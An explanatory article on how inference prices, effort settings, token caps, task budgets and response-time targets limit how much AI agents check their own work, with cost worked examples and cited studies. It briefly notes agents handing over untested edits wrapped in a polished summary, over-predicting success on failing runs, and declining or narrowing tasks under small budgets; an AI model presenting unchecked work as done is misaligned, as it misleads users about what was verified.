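# How inference cost limits the checking AI agents do of their own work

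## What a check is and what it costs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as file readers, shells or web search and reading the results before its next step. People use agents to repair software, answer customers and analyse data. Agents make mistakes, but they could find many of them before handing over the work by rerunning the tests, repeating a calculation or opening a document they have cited. Self-verification is any step an agent takes to check whether its own work is right.

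Checking costs money because running a trained model, which engineers call inference, occupies expensive hardware. Companies that sell access to models charge by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Checks also take time, and someone may be waiting for the result. The price of inference limits how much checking an agent does, and how much it does so depends on a few prices and settings and on who pays.

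### Tokens, the loop and the harness

Providers measure text in tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of one. The model represents each token as a whole number that identifies an entry in its vocabulary. In English, a token is about four characters long. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates in its price list, *Pricing*, that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF is about 125,000.

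*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software on the user's machine combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software runs the tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. Each pass through the loop is a round, and one user request can take hundreds of rounds.

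The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools, runs its tool calls and sets its limits. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In its example, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs the test suite, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. The last step is a check, but the basic loop doesn't require it, since the model could have written its final message straight after the edit. Whether the check happens depends on the model's training, its instructions and the limits in the harness.

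### The kinds of check

The cheapest check needs no tool. A model can review its own reasoning for mistakes before finishing its answer. Developers now train models to do this. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines a reasoning model as a language model optimised to write out intermediate steps and to verify itself more. The model does this checking within a response it was already writing, so the only added cost is the extra tokens.

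Re-reading a file requires a tool call and an extra round, and the agent has to process the file's text again. The harness partly determines the price. Claude Code used to return a short notice instead of the text when an agent reopened an unchanged file. Anthropic (2026) announced in release notes of November 3 that it had removed the notice, so a second reading now returns the whole file, and the user pays for it.

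An agent that runs existing tests avoids the cost of writing them. It only has to issue a command and read the report. If no existing test covers the change, the agent has to write one, and text the model writes costs several times as much as text it reads. A model that has misread the request is also likely to build the same misreading into its test, which will then pass even though the code is wrong.

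Another approach is voting, in which the harness asks the model the same question several times, say five, and takes the most common answer. This multiplies the cost of the work itself. Voting suits short answers such as a number or a category, because it is easy to tell whether two of them match. Two correct fixes to the same program seldom match line for line, so voting on code needs another way to tell which versions are equivalent.

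The most expensive check is usually a separate reviewer, which may be a different model or the same model starting from a blank context. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes an elaborate commercial version in which several agents examine a proposed code change in parallel, each looking for a different kind of fault. A further step then tests their findings against the code's actual behavior to remove false alarms. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

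What a check can find depends less on its cost than on whether it brings in new information. In an unaided review, the model rereads its own answer without any outside evidence. An evidence-based check adds something the model did not produce, such as a test result, a compiler error, the output of a calculation or the text of a source. If an agent has misremembered how a library function behaves, it may well repeat the mistake when it rereads its answer, but running the program would expose it at once. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises users to give the agent tools to see, measure or interact with its result, and adds that quantitative checks are easier for the model to carry out.

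A check that uses a tool is not necessarily evidence-based. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, tested a customer-support agent with the instruction "verify twice" in its prompt, and the model looked up the same order a second time on every refund. Unless the order had changed in between, the second lookup could only return what the model had already read. Similarly, re-reading a file yields new evidence only if the file has changed or the harness has since replaced the earlier text with a summary to save space. Voting is unaided no matter how many samples the harness draws, because they all come from one model and can share a mistake. A separate reviewer's check is evidence-based if the reviewer runs the work rather than only reading it.

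### How the bill adds up

Providers charge for an agent's tokens at three main rates. New input is text the model has not yet processed in this session, such as the user's request, a file or a test report. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning, and it is the most expensive because the model produces it one token at a time. Cached input is context that the provider has recently processed and stored, and it costs far less. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of new input, $40 per million of output and $0.20 per million of cached input for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model in December 2026. A cached token costs 1/40 as much as a new input token and 1/200 as much as an output token.

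Cached input matters so much because the harness sends the full context with every request. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide for users of Claude Code, explains that the model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to send the instructions, every earlier message, and every tool result along with whatever is new. If a round adds a one-line test result to a session of 100,000 tokens, the harness sends all 100,000 tokens plus the new line.

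The effect over a whole session is easy to work out. Suppose each round adds k tokens to the context. The first request then carries k tokens, the next 2k, and request number N carries N·k. The total over N rounds is

k × N(N + 1) / 2,

which grows with the square of the number of rounds. With 2,000 tokens a round, 50 rounds process 2.55 million tokens, although the session contains only 100,000 different ones. Real sessions look much like this. Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPlan*, followed Claude Code through one repair that took 50 calls to the model and 2.70 million tokens, or 54,000 tokens a call. Across their runs with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues, the average was 3.7 million tokens per issue, and 98% of those were cached input.

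Bolin notes that cache hits make computation grow in proportion to the length of the session instead of its square. Users still pay for every cached token in every round, though at a much lower rate, so that part of the bill keeps growing with the square of the session's length. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software issues and found that this kind of work used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. When they studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely, cached input accounted for the most tokens and the most dollars at every stage of the work.

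They also traced a single repair round by round. The charge for the cached context rose slowly and steadily, and the total cost spiked above it when the agent did something that brought in new text, such as running tests. The cost of a check therefore has a fixed part, for reading everything so far, and a variable part, which depends on how much new text the check brings in and how much the model writes in response.

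### A test run at current prices

For example, an agent running on Fable 5.2 might finish an edit with 100,000 tokens of context, all cached. If it runs the tests instead of stopping, it adds one request to the session. That request contains the cached context and 3,000 new tokens, mostly the test report, and the model writes 800 tokens in reply.

| Item | Tokens | Context still cached | Cache expired |
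|---|---|---|---|
| Existing context | 100,000 | $0.020 | $0.800 |
| New input | 3,000 | $0.024 | $0.024 |
| Output | 800 | $0.032 | $0.032 |
| Total | 103,800 | $0.076 | $0.856 |

The run costs about $0.08 with a working cache and about $0.86 without one, eleven times as much for the same test and information. Both totals leave out the charge for storing text in the cache. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens for text it stores for five minutes, instead of the usual $8. Including that charge raises the second total to about $1.06 and leaves the first at about $0.08.

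Long checks can make an agent's cache expire. The standard lifetime is five minutes, which, as Martin points out, begin when the request starts. If the agent waits on a test suite that runs for longer than that, the stored context expires before the results arrive and has to be stored again, at further cost, with the next request. Slow test suites are common in large projects, where errors can be expensive too. Harness developers have begun to work around the problem. Since November 2026, when a background helper agent in Claude Code runs a shell command that takes more than three minutes, the helper can continue without waiting for it to finish, before its cache expires.

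The size of the context matters almost as much. Fable 5.2 accepts up to a million tokens at the same rates. At 900,000 tokens of context, the same test run costs about $0.24 with the cache and about $7.26 without it. A check late in a long session therefore costs more than the same check early on, although by then the agent has done more work that could contain errors.

Prices differ between providers mainly in the cached rate. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same $8 and $40 but at $0.40 for cached input, so the test run costs about $0.10 with the cache and still $0.86 without it. On OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, the run costs about $0.02 with the cache and $0.21 without it. The cached rate has also fallen, which qualifies the finding about Sonnet 4.5, where cached input costs a tenth as much as new input. At that ratio, the existing context in the example would cost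 $0.08, more than the text the check brings in and the model's reply combined. On Fable 5.2, it costs $0.02, about a quarter of the total.

The report also stays in the context after the agent has read it, so its tokens are billed again in every later round. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* warns about this for command output in general. The 3,800 tokens here cost less than a tenth of a cent a round, but over 40 more rounds that comes to $0.03 and adds 40% to the price of the check. The machine that runs the tests may also cost money. OpenAI charges $0.12 for a 20-minute session on a hosted machine with 4 GB of memory, which is more than the tokens cost.

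The same arithmetic applies to the other kinds of check. The token counts below are illustrative round numbers. Each line assumes Fable 5.2 and 100,000 tokens of cached context, except the last, which is Anthropic's own average.

| Check | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second look at own reasoning | 500 output tokens, no extra request | $0.02 |
| Re-reading a file | one request, 3,000 new input, 200 output | $0.05 |
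| Running existing tests | one request, 3,000 new input, 800 output | $0.08 |
| Writing a 2,000-token test and running it | two requests, 5,000 new input, 2,800 output | $0.19 |
| Four more answers for a vote | four requests, 5,000 output each | $0.88 |
| Commercial multi-agent code review | a full review | $15–25 |

The order is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Opening a 125,000-token paper to confirm one citation costs $1.00 in new input alone. A second model at the same prices costs only $0.12 if it reads just a 10,000-token change and writes 1,000 tokens of comments. Giving that reviewer the agent's whole 100,000-token history adds $0.80, because each model has its own cache and the reviewer has to process the history from the start. If each answer in a vote requires a full agent session rather than one response, four more answers add the cost of four more sessions.

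### When a check pays

Whether $0.08 is a lot depends on what the check prevents. If p is the chance that the work is wrong and L is the loss if wrong work goes out, the expected loss without a check is p × L.

A check costs c and can change the work in two ways. It repairs a share d of the work that was wrong; each such case is a helpful fix. It also spoils a share f of the work that was right, when the model talks itself out of a correct answer or "repairs" code that had no fault. Each of those is a harmful flip. After the check, wrong work remains in a fraction p(1 − d) of cases, and the check has made right work wrong in a further fraction (1 − p)f. The expected loss, with the price of the check included, is now

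L × [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f] + c.

The check pays if this is smaller than p × L. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule:

**L × [p·d − (1 − p)·f] > c.**

The bracket is the net share of all work that the check turns from wrong to right. Suppose an agent gets one task in ten wrong, and a test run leads it to repair half of those failures but spoil one in a hundred of its correct results. The bracket is then 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.041. At $0.076, the test run is worth its cost if an error would cost more than about $1.85. After the cache has expired, that threshold rises to about $21. For a $20 review with the same success rates, it is nearly $490. Even $21 is low for most professional work, which suggests that skipping a test run to save tokens is seldom worthwhile for whoever would bear the cost of the error.

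The bracket is negative when p is smaller than f / (d + f), and the check then does harm even if it is free. Suppose an unaided review repairs 20% of wrong answers (d) and spoils 2% of right ones (f). It does harm if the model's error rate is below about 9%. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the review spoils more answers than it repairs, and if each error costs $1,000, it loses $9 per task on average, before token costs. The loss grows with the cost of an error. A review routine that helped a weaker model can also hurt a stronger one, if p falls while d and f stay the same. In practice, d and f have to be measured, and they differ a good deal between unaided reviews and evidence-based checks.

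The rule also implies diminishing returns. After the test run in the example, the chance that the work is still wrong is 5.9%. Another check, equally good and independent of the test run, has a bracket of about 0.020, half the earlier value, so it is worth running only if an error would cost at least about $3.80. Rerunning the same tests is not an independent check. They will mostly miss the same errors again, so d drops close to zero and the rerun adds cost with almost no benefit. The agent should stop checking when the next available check would cost more than it is expected to save.

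In the rule, c has to include the tokens of the check itself, the delay, and the extra rounds the agent spends on repairs when a test fails. The formula assigns no value to finding an error that the agent cannot fix. That undervalues checks somewhat, because the agent can report the problem, and a user who knows that the work is faulty usually loses less than one who finds out later.

The derivation doesn't specify whose losses L counts or whose money c is, so different parties can get different answers from the same facts. Suppose a shop runs a support agent on Fable 5.2 and pays for the tokens. A wrong answer costs the shop about $1 for a reopened ticket and costs the customer $40. With the success rates above, the test run or its equivalent is worth 0.041 × $1, or about $0.04, to the shop. The check costs $0.076, so the shop does better to skip it. If the customer's loss is also counted,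 the check is worth 0.041 × $41, or $1.68, which is more than twenty times its price.

The mismatch can run the other way. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and is well below any usage limit pays nothing extra for another check, so they gain from any check with a positive bracket. They gain even when an error would cost ten cents and the check saves less than half a cent, while somebody else pays for the computation.

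## How effort settings and token limits reduce checking

A developer or user chooses a few settings or keeps the defaults, and those settings affect checking in every later task, without anyone calculating whether each check is worth its cost. The main setting is the effort level, such as low, medium or high, which guides how thoroughly a model works and so how many tokens it uses. Other settings limit the tokens, rounds or money that a run may use.

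### What an effort level changes

The harness sends the effort level to the model with the prompt. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that Anthropic trains its models to behave differently at each level. The level changes how thorough the model is and how certain it has to be before it treats a task as done, but it doesn't set a fixed token allowance. At higher effort, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and double-checks more of its work before it returns to the user. At lower effort, it prefers to ask the user for missing context rather than use tokens to find it. In Hallie's illustration, the model produces about seven times as many tokens for the same prompt at the higher of two levels.

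Hallie advises users to switch to a more capable model if Claude had the right context, clearly tried and still got the task wrong, but to raise the effort level if it skipped a file or didn't run the tests. Anthropic also tells users, in a lesson on the setting, that lower effort means "fewer checks". The model keeps its knowledge and judgment but spends less time planning, exploring options and verifying its work.

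Lower effort also means fewer tool calls, according to *Effort*, Anthropic's documentation for developers. This affects evidence-based checks most, because nearly all of them need a tool, while an unaided review needs only more reasoning. Anthropic's most specific warning is about Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model for high-volume work. When the prompt is a long set of agent instructions, Haiku 5.5 is more likely at low effort to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens.

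The model also adjusts to the task within each effort level. Hallie describes a debugging plan with three possible causes. If the first turns out to be the bug, Claude usually drops the other two investigations. This is a sensible way to save tokens when the model is right. But because the amount of checking depends on the model's own certainty, a model that is confidently wrong may skip the check that would have exposed the error, even at a high effort level. Even when the model does run a check, Anthropic notes that it can process the tool result without any reasoning, at every effort level.

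OpenAI describes its equivalent setting, reasoning effort, mainly as a control on how much the model thinks. *A practical guide to building with GPT-5*, which OpenAI wrote for an earlier generation of models, adds that effort also affects how readily the model calls tools. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 explicitly mentions checking, introducing a "max" level for demanding tasks that need more exploration and verification. Google calls its setting the thinking level. *Gemini 3.5 Flash 最新消息*, the Chinese edition of Google's notes on that model, assigns low to agent work that needs fewer steps and high to work that needs the most thinking and tool use.

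All three companies therefore link effort to tool use or checking, and they are in a good position to know what they trained for. But they describe only tendencies, so a user can't tell how many fewer checks a model makes at low effort than at high effort.

Anthropic warns that when effort is set too high, a model may reach a correct answer, keep checking it, and then switch to a wrong one. It also found that most of Fable 5.2's gain in capability appears by the high effort setting, and that gains above that setting are uneven.

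### Defaults and what the labels mean

Hallie advises users to keep the default level for most tasks, so the default probably matters more than any other level. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Google's *Gemini thinking* give defaults for several current models. The table lists these alongside Anthropic's.

| Model | Default effort level |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium |
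| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | high |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | medium |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal |

Some of these defaults used to be higher. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, but earlier Opus models default to high, so a developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level gets a lower one. Google made the same change in its Flash line, and *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists speed and cost among the reasons. Companies also change defaults on models already in use, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026.

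Effort labels don't show whether Opus 5.5 checks its work less than Opus 5 did, because developers recalibrate the labels for each model. Anthropic warns that a given level on Sonnet 5.5 doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5. It rates Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and it reports that Fable 5 at lower levels often outperforms earlier models at "xhigh", the level above high.

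Those comparisons measure results, which can stay just as good when a model checks less. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so it may match an older model's accuracy with fewer checks. The number of checks can also rise at the same effort setting. Hallie notes that on routine work at equal effort, a larger model uses more tokens than a smaller one, partly on extra verification. By contrast, Opus 4.7 follows the low and medium settings more strictly than Opus 4.6 and keeps more closely to what the user asked for. To find out whether Opus 5.5 at medium checks less than Opus 5 at high, someone would have to run both on the same tasks and count the test runs and re-readings.

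Written instructions can outweigh the effort setting. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra tends to test code thoroughly before it considers a task complete, and that its tests on small tasks can be broader than the task requires. To reduce this testing, OpenAI offers developers a prompt that tells the model not to write tests for reversible, low-impact changes, and to repeat or broaden testing only after new changes, failures or unresolved concerns. By default, then, the model checks more than OpenAI thinks worthwhile, which suggests that providers don't always ship models that check too little. Instructions can also add checks. Anthropic suggests giving Opus 4.7 an explicit checklist when it runs at low effort on a task with several sections.

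### Length penalties in training

A model may have lost some of its checking habits before any user chose a level. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more common. If the score depends only on whether the work is right, the model has no reason to be brief. A developer can add a length penalty:

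reward = (1 if the work is right, 0 if it is wrong) − λT,

where T is the number of tokens in the attempt and λ is the penalty per token. With p, d and f as before (the chance that the work is wrong, the share of wrong work a check repairs and the share of right work it spoils), a check that takes t tokens raises the expected reward only if

**p·d − (1 − p)·f > λt.**

This is the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, with λt in place of c/L, so the penalty makes the model check as if every error caused the same loss. If users pay r per output token, that loss is r/λ.

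Suppose the penalty per token, λ, is 0.00001, so that the penalty on 100,000 tokens cancels the reward for one right answer. At Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens, the implied loss from an error is $4. A 5,000-token review that raises the chance of a right answer by 0.041 would add 0.041 to the expected reward but incur a penalty of 0.05, so training would discourage it. For a user who loses $1,000 from an error, the same review would be worth $41 and cost $0.20 in output tokens. But the developer sets the penalty once, so that user gets a model with the same trained habits as everyone else.

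Which checks an agent drops first depends on which tokens the penalty counts. For a test run with 800 tokens of output and a test report that adds 3,000 tokens of input, the penalty is 0.008 if it covers only output and 0.038 if it covers both. If the run would raise the expected reward by 0.041 before the penalty, it is easily worth doing in the first case and barely worth doing in the second.

In training, a check earns reward only when it leads the agent to fix an error that the grader can detect. If the grader runs a fixed set of tests, an agent that looks for a security hole outside those tests incurs the penalty and earns no reward for the check. Easy training tasks can also discourage checking. At an error rate of 1%, with the same d of 0.5 and f of 0.01, the bracket is slightly negative, so training would discourage the check even without a penalty.

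Some checks are unnecessary. The repeat order lookup that Martin observed on every refund corrected nothing, so a penalty that removed it would save money without reducing accuracy. Hallie writes that Anthropic's staff pay close attention to "overthinking" during training because it makes the model less effective, but doesn't describe how they correct it or how they train the separate effort levels. One plausible method for training the levels would be to apply a larger λ when the prompt specifies a lower level.

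The formula predicts what training will favor, but it doesn't show that a deployed model has lost particular checks. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and count each kind of step they take. Hallie reports no such count for Claude. If a penalty did remove a check at every effort level, raising the level wouldn't bring it back, and the user would have to ask for the check or have the harness run it.

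### What happens when a limit runs out

Unlike an effort level, the other controls set a limit that a run can reach. These limits differ in how much of the run they cover and in whether the model is told about them.

| Control | What it covers | Does the model know? | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token cap | one response | usually not | the provider cuts the response off |
| Step or spending limit | a whole run | only if the harness tells it | the harness stops the run |
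| Task budget | all work on one user message | yes, through a countdown | the model tries to wrap up |

Google describes its token cap as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how the model allocates its thinking, so the model can't ration its tokens to leave room for a check. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, OpenAI and Google both return an incomplete response, which may contain no answer, and still charge for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they first try its reasoning models.

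A model that has found the right answer may deliver nothing if it reaches a tight token cap while checking that answer. The developer can then raise the cap or lower the effort level. Google recommends lowering the effort level to save money without cutting answers short. A lower level tends to reduce checking, as the setting's designers intended.

Since the cap applies to each response separately, an agent can make hundreds of requests without reaching it. Limits on a whole run come from the harness. A step limit, for example, stops the agent after a fixed number of rounds. Docker's *Budget* describes how a developer using Docker's software for running agents can cap the money, tokens or working time of a run. A run that crosses a limit stops with a message naming that limit. There is no limit by default. If the developer sets one for the whole run, all the agents share it, so a separate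 reviewer uses part of the same budget as the agent whose work it is supposed to review.

Any such limit tends to leave too little for the final check, because an agent can't test an edit before making it. If finding the fault takes more tokens than expected, fewer remain for testing. Suppose the limit is 50,000 tokens and a typical fix takes 40,000. That leaves 10,000 for testing, but a fix that takes 48,000 leaves only 2,000, too few for the 3,800-token test run in the earlier example. Longer tasks are often harder, so an error is more likely and a check would be more useful. When the harness stops the run at the limit, the edits already made stay in the files, untested.

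### Task budgets

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory limit on everything the model does in response to one user message, including its reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The provider inserts a running countdown into the conversation, and the model uses it to pace itself and to finish by summarizing its findings or reporting its progress. Claude may exceed the budget if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing, so developers who want a firm limit must also set a token cap.

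The countdown at least lets the model plan for a final check, but the check still competes with other output for tokens. Suppose a developer sets a budget of 64,000 tokens and the agent has used 55,000 when its edit is ready. A closing report of 6,000 tokens would leave 3,000, but the test run needs 3,800. The agent can shorten the report, exceed the budget or skip the tests. Anthropic trains the model to finish gracefully, and an untested edit with a good summary may well appear to meet that goal.

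The task budget also puts evidence-based checks at a disadvantage, because Anthropic counts a token of test output the same as a token the model writes, although the written token costs five times as much. In a Fable 5.2 session with 100,000 tokens of cached context, the test run costs about 3.8 times as much as a 500-token second look at the model's own reasoning, but it uses 7.6 times as much of the budget. Cached context costs money but doesn't count against the budget, so above roughly 480,000 tokens the comparison reverses, and the test run's disadvantage is greater in money than in budget.

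A developer can raise the budget partway through a task to allow for a test, but the stored cache won't match the new budget, so running the test costs as much as if the cache had expired.

In the June 2026 edition of the guide, Anthropic warned that Claude might decline a task, narrow it sharply or stop early with a partial result if the budget was far too small. Its example was 20,000 tokens, the smallest budget Anthropic accepts, for several hours of coding. Declining at the start is arguably better for the user than handing over unchecked work, because the user at least knows that the job isn't done. The budget feature isn't available in Claude Code, so developers have to build it into their own agents.

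### Whether agents can judge what remains

A countdown gives the model the number of tokens left. To save some for checking its work, the model also has to know how many the rest of the job will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues) tested whether agents can estimate that number.

Researchers first let each agent work through a task without a limit and recorded every round. They then replayed the recording up to each point, told the same model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or answer that it could no longer finish within the limit. Using a recording kept what the model used for estimating separate from what it used for the task.

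They ran five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, questions that needed several searches, real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. The software tasks had a limit of 160 rounds. For tasks that the agent went on to complete, a range scored zero if it missed the true remaining cost R. Otherwise it scored

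max(0, 1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / R),

so a narrow range earned more than a wide one. In one of their examples, an agent looking up where the author of *The Hobbit* studied still needed 570 tokens after its first search. Its estimate of 450 to 700 would score 1 − 250/570, or 0.56.

The models did poorly. On the software issues, even the best model's ranges contained the true cost less than half the time.

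| Model | Issues solved | Ranges containing the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% |

Skill at the task correlated only weakly with skill at budgeting, at about 0.35 across models and settings. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and setting, ranges that were too low outnumbered ranges that were too high at every stage of the work. Within a setting, weaker models gave more optimistic ranges than stronger ones.

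On runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most of the change in their predictions came in the last fifth of the run. By then there may be little of the budget left for a check or a useful account of what went wrong. Lin and colleagues also calculated that if a harness stopped each run as soon as the model declared success impossible, it would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Some of the saved tokens could be used to check other runs.

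The experiment didn't measure checking, and the agents never had to ration their own tokens. All five models are also older than the ones in the table of defaults. Still, underestimating token use matters for final checks. An agent that expects to need 5,000 more tokens but actually needs 9,000 will plan a test run and then not have enough tokens left to do it.

Training helped with part of the problem. Lin and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. On Sokoban, the examples alone raised its accuracy at predicting whether it would finish from 25.5% to about 90%. After both stages, the share of its predicted ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47%. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed, and the model either called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. Models trained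 on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another, so a developer would probably have to repeat the training for each kind of work. A harness that sets aside tokens for a final test run before the agent starts doesn't need the model's estimate.

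## How response-time targets reduce checking

An agent can have plenty of tokens left and still skip a check because somebody is waiting for its answer. Some developers set a response-time target, for example as a timeout in the harness, and others hear from users that the product is slow. Both have a reason to cut steps that delay the answer, and a check adds delay even when it finds no errors.

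### Checks in sequence and in parallel

Latency is the delay between a request and its answer. In each round, an agent waits for the model's first token, for the rest of the model's output, and for any tools to run. Its latency is the total of these waits over all rounds. The time the model takes to write the rest of its output is the number of output tokens divided by the model's speed in tokens per second.

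OpenAI commits to more than 80 tokens a second on GPT-5.6 Sol, 99% of the time, in *Fast mode for API Customers*, its price list for quicker service. At 80 tokens a second, a 4,000-token review of a finished answer adds 50 seconds. A second review of the same length adds another 50 if it starts when the first one ends. If the harness sends both requests at once, both reviews finish after about 50 seconds. The user pays for 8,000 output tokens either way. When parallel checks take different amounts of time, the slowest one determines the added delay.

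| Check | Output tokens | Added wait at 80 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Second look at own reasoning | 500 | 6 seconds |
| Running existing tests | 800 | 10 seconds, plus the tests themselves |
| One review | 4,000 | 50 seconds |
| Two reviews, one after the other | 8,000 | 100 seconds |
| Two reviews at once | 8,000 | 50 seconds |
| Four more answers for a vote, one after the other | 20,000 | 250 seconds |
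| Four more answers for a vote, all at once | 20,000 | close to zero |

Voting gains the most from running in parallel because all five answers can start together, so the added wait is only the extra time the slowest one needs. A review can't start until there is something to review, and if it finds a fault, the agent has to make a repair and check that too. Adding reviewers doesn't shorten this sequence. A tight response-time target therefore favors voting, which brings in no outside evidence, over running a test, reading the report, fixing the code and testing again.

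A voice agent with one second to reply can generate about 80 tokens, or roughly 60 words. It can start speaking while the model is still writing, so only the work before the first few words has to fit in that second. Suppose the model takes a quarter of a second to produce its first token and needs 20 tokens to begin its sentence. That leaves time for 40 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and checks. The 4,000-token review would take fifty times the full 80 tokens. The agent can check the rest of the sentence while it speaks, but the caller may hear a mistake before the agent catches it.

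The time a user spends waiting for a check can also cost more than the tokens, and the earlier rule for when a check is worth running counts both. Waiting through the 50-second review takes $1.25 of an engineer's time at $90 an hour, while the review's output costs $0.16 at OpenAI's fast rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the review had the same success rates as the test run in the earlier example, it would be worth running when an error costs more than about $34, or about $4 if the engineer does something else in the meantime. How much checking is worthwhile can therefore depend on whether the user waits for the agent.

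### How long deployed agents may take

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Agents in Production* that most deployed agents have minutes to answer. They interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then restricted the survey results to 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 53 respondents who gave a tolerable delay, 66% allowed minutes or longer. Some 17% had set no explicit limit.

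The interviews help explain why. Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. The alternative was usually a busy person, and teams said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as giving the task to a colleague. A 50-second review fits easily into that schedule. In the survey, 14.8% of respondents called latency a critical blocker to deployment and 59.3% said it was worse than they wanted but good enough, though fewer than 30 people answered that question.

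Five of the 20 teams needed real-time responses. Two of those five were building voice agents, and both named latency as their main challenge. One of the 20 teams had prepared a database of request types and the tool calls each type needs. When a new request arrives, the software finds a similar one and reuses its stored actions, which is orders of magnitude faster than reasoning. Skipping the reasoning also removes a chance for the model to notice that the stored actions don't fit.

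Pan and colleagues found that teams commonly manage latency with a hard limit on steps or model calls, usually set by rule of thumb. Of 60 deployed systems, 68% ran for fewer than 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. If an agent limited to five steps needs four to do the work, it can run one test but can't fix any problem the test finds.

Besides latency, teams cited the complexity of the problems and the unpredictability of the models' plans as reasons for step limits. When an agent reaches its limit, a person often checks its work. Among the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to validate the output. In these systems, a short run may leave the checking to an employee, whose time costs much more per minute than the model's.

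These figures suggest that response-time targets don't always displace checking, but the evidence is limited. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events for people who build agents, and the researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The delay a team says it can tolerate also doesn't show how much of that time its agent spends on checks.

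### What faster output costs

A developer can keep a check and shorten the wait by paying for faster output. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a service that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed. Willison (February 2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reported that fast mode for Opus 4.6 launched at six times the standard price. Fast mode for Opus 4.8 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the standard rates of $5 and $25 that *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* quotes from Anthropic's launch post.

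OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists the same maximum speedup of 2.5 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, also at twice the standard rate. OpenAI's *Speed* lists a worse deal for Codex subscribers, with GPT-5.5 running 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the credits. Google's *Priority inference* lists a surcharge for quick replies and a discount for slow ones.

| Service | Speed | Price against standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fast mode, Opus 4.6 at launch | 2.5 times standard | 6 times |
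| Anthropic fast mode, Opus 4.8 | up to 2.5 times standard | 2 times |
| OpenAI fast mode, GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 2.5 times standard | 2 times |
| Codex fast mode, GPT-5.5 | 1.5 times standard | 2.5 times |
| Google priority | seconds | 1.75 to 2 times |
| Google flex | target of 1 to 15 minutes | half |
| Google batch | up to 24 hours | half |

OpenAI also halves its prices for batch work, so a check can cost four times as much when the user needs it quickly. The output of a 4,000-token review on GPT-6 Astra costs $0.10 in a batch, $0.20 at the standard rate and $0.40 in fast mode. Batches suit a single review of the day's finished work, but not an agent's loop, because each round might have to wait hours for the previous one to finish.

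Fast mode looks cheap for a single review when someone is waiting. If GPT-5.6 Sol writes 80 tokens a second in fast mode and 32 at standard speed, the review takes 50 seconds instead of 125. Fast mode adds $0.08 for the output and $0.04 for rereading 100,000 tokens of cached context. Saving those 75 seconds therefore costs $0.12, or a little under $6 an hour, far less than an engineer's wage.

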